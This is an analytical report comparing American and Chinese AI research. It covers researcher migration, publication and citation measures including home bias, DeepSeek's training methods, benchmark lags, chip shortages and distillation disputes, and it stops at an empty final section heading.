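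In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a scholar at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expected students and mid-career engineers to move less, while elite researchers and founders would still have the contacts and money to cross borders. But China's September measures affect the elite most, so both groups may end up moving less. Li worried most about losing what he called "the tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people carry with them but papers leave out.

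### Few foreigners move to China

China keeps more of its own graduates than it used to, but it attracts very few from universities elsewhere. Multiplying Ma and Yang's 57% by 69% gives 39.3% as the share of all authors who took their first degree in China and worked there. In total, 40.6% of authors worked in China. The difference is 1.3 points, so only about 3% of authors working in China had taken their first degree in another country, or up to 5% allowing for rounding. Among authors working in the United States, the share was about two thirds.

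The Chinese government has been trying to change this by introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The article's main evidence is the Carnegie study's finding that in 2025, 30 Chinese-origin researchers worked in America for every American-origin researcher in China.

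This ratio compares two groups of people by where they took their first degree and where they now work. Some reports misread it as a count of people who moved in 2025, or even of Chinese researchers going home. An American-origin researcher in China may well be a Chinese citizen who took a first degree in the United States and then returned, so the number of foreigners could be even smaller.

The 30-to-1 ratio also partly reflects the number of researchers each country trains. China produces 4.4 times as many NeurIPS authors as the United States. Adjusting for that difference, a Chinese-origin author is about seven times as likely to work in America as an American-origin author is to work in China.

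In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but that figure is based on so few people that comparing it with the 2025 ratio gives only weak evidence of progress for China. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had 867 authors, of whom at most about 170 were Chinese-origin researchers working abroad. A ratio of 46 to 1 therefore means that the sample included at most three American-origin researchers in China, and one or two more would have lowered the ratio to 30. The 2025 ratio is more reliable, but it too is based on at most about 60 people in China.

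Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is close to the difference between the number of authors who work in the country and the number who took their first degree there, so these are not one year's migration figures either. China can therefore have the largest net loss in the world and still employ more of these researchers than any other country.

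IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports experts' caution that many people in the study probably decided to study or work in America several years ago, before the latest American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. Most of China's incentives are also too recent to have influenced where researchers who published in 2025 were working. If foreign researchers who can no longer get into the United States start choosing China, they will first appear in author lists in the late 2020s. So far, Singapore looks like the stronger alternative in Asia, as both of its main universities entered Ma and Yang's top 20 institutions in 2025.

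## What Chinese AI papers show about research quality

China publishes two to three times as many AI papers as the United States, but its lead shrinks on stricter measures of quality. The two countries have similar numbers of papers at the top conferences, with China usually ahead. The United States still has slightly more of the most-cited papers and clearly more of the papers that conference organisers pick for talks.

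Most of the latest figures come from three sources. The *AI Index Report 2026* is an annual survey of the field by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) covers the April 2026 ICLR conference, where about 4% of accepted papers were selected for talks.

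| Measure | China | United States | Hong Kong | Credit for shared papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 17.8% | 7.3% | separate | full credit to each country |
| AI papers, 2025 (Hung) | 35.9% | 12.0% | separate | split among authors |
| ICLR 2026 posters (AI World) | about 40% | about 30% | not stated | by author affiliation |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 41 | 46 | separate | full credit to each country |
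| ICLR 2026 talks (AI World) | about 30% | about 40% | not stated | by author affiliation |

### How the counting rule changes the result

Hung gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Suppose also that the US authors work at two universities and that one of them is the first author. Four common rules would then each divide the credit differently.

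| Rule | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split equally among authors | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Full credit to each institution | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First author's country only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

China gets as much credit as the United States under the first rule and a quarter as much under the second. If the Chinese author were listed first, China would get all the credit under the last rule.

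*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) reports that nearly half of the papers in leading AI journals and conferences in 2020 had authors in more than one country. China and the United States are the most frequent partners, with about 12.4% of international collaborations, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). These figures suggest that around 6% of AI papers have authors in both countries. That overlap is large enough to change which country leads when their results are close, but too small to create a three-to-one lead.

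### The number of papers

Hung's share for China is twice Stanford HAI's, mainly because the two treat missing data differently. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the papers but kept them in the total. Hung's shares cover only papers with a known affiliation, about half of all AI papers in the database. Excluding the papers with no known country would raise Stanford HAI's 2024 figures to 29% for China, compared with Hung's 33%, and 12% for the United States.

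Digital Science found a similar lead in a different database, with China's AI output in 2024 matching that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). The company counted only about 60,000 AI papers worldwide that year, while Stanford HAI counted 258,000, so China's lead in volume holds under both a narrow and a broad definition of AI.

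The number of AI papers a country publishes has been a poor guide to its research strength in the past. By Hung's figures, China overtook the United States in AI papers in about 2006 and published 28.7% of the world's total in 2010, nearly twice the American share. Yet in 2019 only 11% of NeurIPS authors worked in China, while 59% worked in the United States. China's share of AI papers also fell to 17.0% in 2015 before recovering, a swing that probably doesn't reflect changes in its research ability.

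### Acceptance at top conferences

To get a paper into a conference, researchers must persuade several expert reviewers. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions in 2026, or 27%, according to the ICML (2026) fact sheet. Acceptance is still a modest standard, because a minor improvement counts the same as a major discovery. A country can also have a high share of accepted papers simply because its researchers submit many.

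At ICML 2025 the United States had 5,920 author entries and China had 5,521, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. China was ahead at NeurIPS later that year, with 41% of authors to the United States' 34%, and had about a third more affiliations than the United States on posters at ICLR 2026. China's lead at the later conferences could reflect a rapid trend or just differences between the conferences.

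An analysis of ICLR 2026 by computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy went viral because it seemed to show a much larger Chinese lead. He gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on. Among the top 50 institutions, mainland China had about 44% of the total, Hong Kong 7.7% and the United States 32%, as reported in South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*. When he instead split the credit for each paper among its institutions, the mainland had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

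The rule change probably does not explain all of this drop. Countries other than China and the United States had at most a quarter of the first total but 44% of the second, so the second calculation almost certainly covered many institutions outside the top 50. The ratio between the two countries is a safer comparison, and it fell from 1.4 to almost exactly 1. Some of that fall must come from Chinese papers listing more institutions each, and some from American research being spread over more universities outside the top 50.

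The United States leads China by 0.2 points in the split count, so adding even a small Hong Kong share to the mainland's would put China first. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China in its studies of NeurIPS authors. Stanford HAI and Hung do not, but people often quote their figures alongside MacroPolo's.

### Citations per paper

Citations are evidence of a paper's influence, because researchers usually cite work they have found useful. Stanford HAI found that Chinese papers received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024 and American papers received 12.6%. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.16 for China and 1.73 for the United States, so the average American paper received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one.

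In Hung's data, by contrast, Chinese AI papers have averaged more citations than American ones since around 2019, and by 2025 the averages were about 38 and 15. He also compared 11 countries and the European Union on "high-impact" papers, meaning those in the top quarter for citations per year. China had about 48% of these and 38% of all papers in the group, while the United States had a slightly smaller share of high-impact papers than of all papers.

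Both studies used the OpenAlex database but identified AI papers differently. Hung's averages are hard to believe, because papers need time to collect citations and very few fields could average 38 within months. The underlying data probably contain an error, so Stanford HAI's result deserves more weight. Hung warns that citations measure influence and cannot establish quality.

The 100 most-cited papers of each year are a stricter test. The United States had an author on 64 of them in 2021, 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024, while China had 33, 34, 34 and 41. The gap narrowed mostly because the American count fell. China's only large gain came in 2024, and that year's ranking is still likely to change as citations accumulate.

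Hong Kong had 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. Adding these to the mainland's 41 would count some papers twice, because they have authors in both places. If at least six of the 15 had no mainland author, the mainland and Hong Kong together would have more of the top 100 than the United States.

### Home bias

Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more than its share of the field would predict. This home bias inflates the citation counts of large countries most, because they have more researchers citing domestic work. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured the effect in *Paper tiger?* with a method that economists use to study international trade.

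They took 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals, and 202 million citations to them. Chinese papers supplied 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles, and American papers supplied 37.1% of the citations to American ones. A large country would have a high home share even if nobody cared about nationality, so the economists needed a benchmark. They asked what would happen if every paper in the world were equally likely to cite a given article. The home share would then equal the country's share of the world's papers, which gives a simple definition:

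home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of the world's papers

China had the largest home bias, at 42.3 percentage points, followed by India and Iran at 23.2 each. The United States had a bias of 15.9 points. Subtracting the reported bias from the home share gives a benchmark of about 15% for China and 21% for the United States. China's bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and rose steadily afterwards, while those of other countries hardly changed.

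To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the benchmark level and left its foreign citations unchanged. This cuts a country's total by exactly its home bias, which is 42% for China and 16% for the United States. China's total falls from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million, and the United States' total falls from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

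A newer study, *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026), found instead that China's home bias was no stronger than that of other large countries and had declined for about 15 years. It used about 45 million publications from 1980 to 2025. Deng, Ma and Liu repeatedly shuffled the citations among papers at random, keeping publication years and each paper's number of citations fixed. They then compared the real home share with the shuffled one.

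Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate home bias. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected home share of citations from the actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose a country's share of the world's papers grows from 10% to 30%, while its home share of citations grows from 40% to 60%. Its home bias stays at 30 points by subtraction but falls from 4 to 2 by division. Division therefore tends to make a fast-growing country look less biased, since its home share can't exceed 100%.

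A third calculation avoids this ceiling by comparing how often domestic and foreign papers cite a country's work. On the figures in *Paper tiger?*, the average Chinese paper cited Chinese articles about 7.6 times as often as the average foreign paper did. The ratio is 2.2 for the United States and about 10 for India. China's home bias is therefore much stronger than that of the United States, but China is not the outlier it appears to be under subtraction.

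Deng and colleagues point out that if the best work on a subject comes from China, Chinese researchers are right to cite it. Qiu and colleagues have some evidence against this defence, having found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to link articles on the same topic. They suggest that Chinese researchers may cite senior colleagues who have power over grants and promotions, but did not test this.

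The correction also assumes that foreign citations are fair, and they may not be. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) reports that, in its raw data, American chemists cited Chinese articles half as often as articles from other countries. Across all sciences, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that China cites American research far more readily than the United States cites Chinese research. If foreigners overlook good Chinese papers, removing home citations makes China look worse than it is. China's true position probably lies between its raw and corrected ranks.

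### Does the correction apply to AI?

*Paper tiger?* counted citations only to journal articles published up to 2021, and AI researchers send their best work to conferences, so China's fall from second to fourth can't be applied directly to AI. However, China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields covered, including computer science; the exceptions were space science and pharmacology. Citations to Chinese AI papers therefore probably have some home bias too.

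AI researchers in China and the United States cite each other and write papers together less often than chance would predict. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and compared the citations and joint papers between each pair of countries with those in random networks of the same size. The shortfall between China and the United States grew after 2000. It lowers citation totals for American papers as well as Chinese ones, because each country's papers have fewer readers in the other.

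As a rough test, applying the corrections for journal science to Stanford HAI's AI citation shares reduces China's from 20.6% to 11.9% and America's from 12.6% to 10.6%. China would still lead narrowly in total citations, but with far more papers. The correction for AI should be smaller than this, because China publishes a much larger share of AI papers than of science papers overall, which makes a high share of citations from within the country less surprising.

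Home bias also makes the top-100 list less reliable, because citations from a paper's own country can lift it into the most-cited group. Deng and colleagues cite a Japanese government study of each country's most-cited tenth of articles. It found that 62% of citations to the Chinese articles came from China, while 24% of citations to the American articles came from the United States. Nobody seems to have published a top-100 list for AI that corrects for home bias.

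### Bonuses, bought papers and retractions

For years Chinese universities paid researchers for each paper in an international journal. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected the payment rules of 100 universities and found bonuses of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. Hospitals and universities also required papers for promotion, which created demand for "paper mills", businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless articles.

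In 2023, the publisher Hindawi retracted thousands of articles from journals that paper mills had exploited, including several computing journals. *Nature* counted nearly 14,000 retraction notices from all publishers that year, about three quarters of them for papers with a co-author in China.

That is far more than China's share of the world's research, but the retracted papers are a small part of Chinese output. Chinese scientists published 584,407 papers in 2018 (Marginson, 2021, *‘All things are in flux’*). Even if all the roughly 10,500 retracted papers had come from that year, they would have been under 2% of its output. But publishers certainly miss many fakes, and the number of retractions depends on how hard they look.

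The government has tried to change the incentives. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to judge researchers on a few representative works instead of how many they publish. In late 2023 the education ministry ordered universities to investigate all their retractions since the start of 2021. These measures address the right problem, but papers still count heavily towards researchers' careers.

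Misconduct mostly weakens paper counts as evidence. Stanford HAI's total for 2024 includes about 124,000 journal papers, twice the number from conferences, and many are in journals that leading AI researchers never read. Fake papers also cite one another, which can inflate citation totals. Fake papers are much less likely to pass review at NeurIPS or ICLR, and even less likely to be selected for a talk there.

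### Solid work or new ideas?

People who accept that Chinese AI research is competent still disagree about its originality. Some think Chinese researchers mainly improve on ideas from elsewhere and rarely change the field. Others think this was once true but that Chinese research is now as original as work done elsewhere.

The talks at ICLR 2026 support the first view. Chinese institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on posters and 30% of those on talks, while American institutions had about 30% and 40%. Among accepted papers, a Chinese affiliation was therefore a little over half as likely as an American one to be on a talk. With about 200 talks, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may partly reflect reputation, since many papers appear online before review and organisers can often guess who wrote them.

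But the gap used to be much wider. The few Chinese-born authors with talks at NeurIPS 2018 were all at American institutions or about to join one. Eight years later, institutions in China account for almost a third of the affiliations on talks at a comparable conference, so the 2018 talks were a poor guide to what Chinese institutions could produce.

Prizes are an even stricter test, but there are too few of them to show whether Chinese institutions win as often as their number of papers would predict. ICLR honoured three papers in 2026, and AI World lists no Chinese institution on any of them. Two came from the United States, including one honourable mention, and one from Germany and Switzerland. If the three had been chosen at random, each with a 40% chance of being Chinese, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none was. NeurIPS, however, gave best-paper awards to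 a team from Peking University and ByteDance in 2024, for a method of generating images, and to a team led by Alibaba in 2025, for a change to the design of language models.

Invitations to speak have changed more slowly, because organisers tend to invite people for work they did years earlier. The machine learning researcher Tie-Yan Liu became the first invited speaker at NeurIPS from a mainland Chinese university or institute only in 2026, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

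Deng and colleagues tried to measure originality directly, using what later papers cite. If a paper replaces the older work it builds on, later researchers should cite it and stop citing its sources. For a paper P and one of its references R, their score is:

(papers citing only P − papers citing both) ÷ (papers citing P, R or both)

Suppose 60 later papers cite only P, 20 cite both and 20 cite only R. The score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score of 1 means P has completely displaced R, and a negative score means more papers cite both than cite only P. Deng and colleagues average this score over all of a paper's references. They then use the same formula to check whether later papers displace P, because a lasting breakthrough should displace earlier papers without being displaced itself.

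Chinese papers have converged with Western ones since 2000 on the first test but still lag on the second, although the gap is narrowing. These results cover journal articles in all sciences, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers' tendency to cite work from their own country could also distort the results. A Chinese paper will look more original than it is if Chinese researchers cite it but omit the American work it builds on, and less original if Americans cite only that earlier work.

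Citation counts can also mislead about originality, because researchers cite useful surveys, datasets and software as well as new ideas. China's 41 papers in the top 100 show that its researchers do widely used work, but not how much of that work changed what other researchers worked on. The residual networks paper by Kaiming He and his colleagues did change the field, though it came from Microsoft's lab in Beijing rather than a Chinese institution.

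The evidence is consistent with a gap that has narrowed greatly but not closed. Some of the narrowing may also come from American companies publishing less. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even though companies built over 90% of the notable models released in 2025. The number of American papers in the top 100 fell by 12 between 2022 and 2024. If most of the 13 missing industry papers would have been American, secrecy could explain nearly all of that loss. China would then appear to be catching up partly because American companies had stopped publishing some of their best ideas.

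## What the labs' methods and models show

The leading AI companies keep much of their best work secret, so the models they release and the methods that others copy are better evidence of their researchers' ability than their papers are. DeepSeek has invented methods that labs in Europe and America now use, but the best Chinese models are roughly eight months behind the best American ones. It is hard to judge talent from that gap, because Chinese labs have far fewer chips, which holds their models back however good their researchers are. The US government also accuses them of training on American models' answers, and if they do, their models make their researchers look better than they are.

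### Learning from a group of answers

Language models learn to reason partly by trial and error, in a process called reinforcement learning. In a standard method that OpenAI published in 2017, a second neural network predicts how well each answer will do, and the model learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. The second network is usually about as large as the model, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power.

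DeepSeek's researchers found a way to do without it. They published group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024 and later used it to train the company's R1 reasoning model. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
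4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the model answers a maths question four times.

| Right answers | Average score | Standard deviation | Result for each right answer | Result for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

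A right answer to a hard question counts three times as much as a right answer to an easy one. If the model's four answers to a question are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from that question.

Several Western developers describe using GRPO in their technical reports. The French company Mistral used a modified version for Magistral, its first reasoning model, in 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia used GRPO for its largest Llama-Nemotron model, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on it for Olmo 3. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough detail about their training methods to show whether they also use it.

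### Remembering more in less space

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each new token, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is. The model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them: a "key", used to calculate relevance, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. It stores a separate pair for each of the many attention "heads" in every layer, so a long document can fill a chip's memory.

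DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, published in May 2024, stores one short summary of each token instead of its full keys and values. The model rebuilds the keys and values from the summary when it needs them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, each with a 128-number key and a 128-number value, so storing them in full would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 576 for the summary. For a text of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the summaries take about 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

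Most developers had already reduced this memory use by letting attention heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets, a common choice, a model of V3's size would need about 25 gigabytes. Compared with that approach, DeepSeek's reduction was closer to fourfold than 57-fold. DeepSeek also found in its tests that models using the summaries gave better answers than models using full storage. Mistral adopted the same design for its Large 3 model in December 2025, and Moonshot AI uses it in Kimi K2.

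A later DeepSeek method, sparse attention, reduces computation as well as memory traffic. A small component that needs little computation scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism then processes only the 2,048 that seem most relevant. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has adopted the method, according to Chan, who testified to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the chip analyst Brendan Burke said that Chinese algorithms had cut the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude". He thought Chinese labs had looked for such savings because they had less computing power to waste.

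All three methods improve on ideas from American companies, since Google researchers introduced the form of attention that language models use. But they are real inventions, and competitors with more money and chips chose to copy two of them. A company can't get such a method by copying a rival model's answers, so these methods are the clearest evidence that some Chinese labs have excellent researchers, though they are little help in estimating how many there are.

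### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The most detailed estimate for 2026 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school exams, where a statistician can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who got what right:

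chance that a model solves a task = σ(the model's ability − the task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 sets of tasks, weighting cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

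CAISI estimated the gap in months by drawing trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models and measuring how much later the Chinese line reached the same score. DeepSeek V4's nearest American equivalent was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of test explains much of the difference. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private set of programming tasks built by CAISI, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones deserve more weight. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing any scores and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions.

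The same problem affects the claim that the two countries are about equal in AI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford HAI's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. A small percentage gap can represent many months of work, especially on tests where all good models score highly.

The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. Models come out every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag: match the Chinese model to the next American one above it, match it to the next one below, or compare smooth trend lines, which scaling01 prefers. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best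 closed models by four months and 8 index points. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months.

The lag also depends on when models are released, so China would have appeared to be catching up in July 2025 but falling behind that December. By Epoch AI's scores, Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 in July, 100 days after OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, seven and a half months after o3.

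Newer scores are available for the end of 2026, but no equally careful estimate of the gap in months. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, on 8 December. American companies held all the top ten places. The best Chinese model, from the Shanghai start-up MiniMax, came twelfth.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Chinese or open models' lag |
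|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models of any country, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis, via Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 18 points (47 to 65) |

In January the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index was 4 points. In October the company introduced a harder test, with more private questions and more long tasks that a model must complete alone, so gaps from before and after the change are not comparable. On the new test, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, because the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

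An 18-point gap may not mean a long lag. American models would gain 18 points in under four months if they kept gaining 7 points every six weeks, and in about seven months at half that speed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November. About eight months remains the best single estimate for general ability, and the lag has probably grown since the spring. All these comparisons use released models, so they exclude any better models that companies have not released.

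The gap is wider in some skills. In July, British and American testing institutes gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about half the time.

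### Where Chinese labs lead

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family had the largest following on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that other developers had made over 100,000 adapted versions. A June 2026 article on Huxiu reported that Chinese models made up about 41% of the site's downloads over a year. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which regards these models as a threat, found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

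American companies compete less with Chinese labs in freely downloadable models, because the leading ones sell access to their best models instead of giving them away. Download counts also reflect popularity and price as much as quality. OpenAI did release a free model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Epoch AI scored it 5.6 points below the Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released two weeks earlier.

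Low cost used to be a second advantage of Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests in the spring. By December, at least some Chinese models had lost that advantage. According to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

### Fewer chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that they would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. A lab can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but that takes more electricity and harder engineering.

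The difference between companies is larger still. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have the computing power of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's AI research team and over 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which would have the equivalent of fewer than 50,000.

The shortage affects daily work. Lim (2026) reported in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who don't pay. The same month, the US government barred overseas data centres with advanced AI chips from serving companies based in China. Chan also pointed to a shortage of capital, especially at start-ups, so export controls are not the only cause.

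Researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and must train smaller models, so the gap in results should be larger than any gap in skill. Comparing models by the computing used to train them is one way to test this. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much computing to train R1 as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later. R1 scored 2.3 points lower, or about two months of progress at the usual pace. Alibaba and OpenAI used almost the same amount for Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3 scored higher.

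On this evidence, Chinese labs get at least as much out of a given amount of computing as American ones. The comparison has weaknesses. The scores have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, and the estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. OpenAI also designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip and had a commercial reason not to give away its best work.

Anthropic says Chinese labs have "world-class talent" but are held back by a lack of computing power. The company wants tighter export controls, which are easier to justify if chips are the labs' weak point. But chips don't explain everything, since MiniMax, a start-up, has the top Chinese model while the much richer Tencent is outside the top twenty.

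### Learning from American models

In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but American companies forbid customers from building competing models this way.

Mahmood, another witness at the April hearing, described a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic made a similar charge against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the White House made one in an April memo against "foreign entities, principally based in China". In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens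 from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that this was "the core" of their development strategy.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and told reporters that the country's progress came from "self-reliance". Its embassy in Washington had already called the White House's version "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the dispute as extending older American complaints about stolen intellectual property, and expect it to lead to new sanctions. DeepSeek had answered part of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by such models.

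Some distillation probably took place, since many of the accusers have access to the companies' usage records, but it is much less clear how much it helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of output from American models would be under 1% of that. But a little good data late in training can have a large effect. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it used 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1, to turn much smaller models into good reasoners.

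The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that this lag is evidence of distillation, because a regular cycle of distillation and release would explain it better than independent research would. But the lag hasn't been very regular, and swung from three months to seven and a half during 2025. Any competent follower that reads published research and studies rivals' products would also stay some months behind.

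CAISI's results fit the accusation of distillation a little better. A model trained on another model's answers should do well on familiar kinds of questions and less well on new ones, which is roughly how DeepSeek V4 performed. But intensive preparation for public tests would produce the same pattern without distillation.

Chinese labs have fallen behind since October, as American companies have been making their models harder to distil. That is what we would expect if the Chinese labs depended on distillation. But in the same months the United States tightened its chip rules and American labs released new models unusually fast, either of which could also explain the gap.

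No one knows how many months differences in chips or the use of distillation add to or take off the eight-month lag, so the effect of talent can't be isolated. The lag is weak evidence that Chinese researchers are worse, because their American rivals have many times the computing power, and near parity on public tests is equally weak evidence that they are as good.

### When AI does some of the research

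AI systems now do part of the work of AI researchers, which could make the number of researchers less important. Huxiu reported that Claude, supervised by humans, led under 1% of Anthropic's model development tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents did half a working day's work per researcher per day in May and 5.7 working days' work in October.

Output has grown much more slowly than those hours. In the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter at OpenAI ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025. If experiments were a fair measure of research, 1,000 people would now do as much as 1,680 did in 2025. That gain is larger than the advantage China would get from its 1.2-to-1 lead in NeurIPS authors if everyone were equally productive. But more experiments may not lead to more discoveries, and other American labs may not have made the same gain as OpenAI.

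Chinese labs can use AI in the same way. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS. But Chinese models are weaker at this kind of work. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new test in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on autonomous research, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's real advantage was the number of "AI workers" its chips could run. If that is right, chips increasingly replace graduates as a source of research labour, and a company with 36 times DeepSeek's computing could run far more agents than DeepSeek could hire people. But agents need the same chips as experiments. A lab that already lacks the computing to run all its experiments gains little from agents that propose more, and may gain more from a few people who can tell which experiments are worth running.

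## Who works at Chinese AI labs and how they are hired

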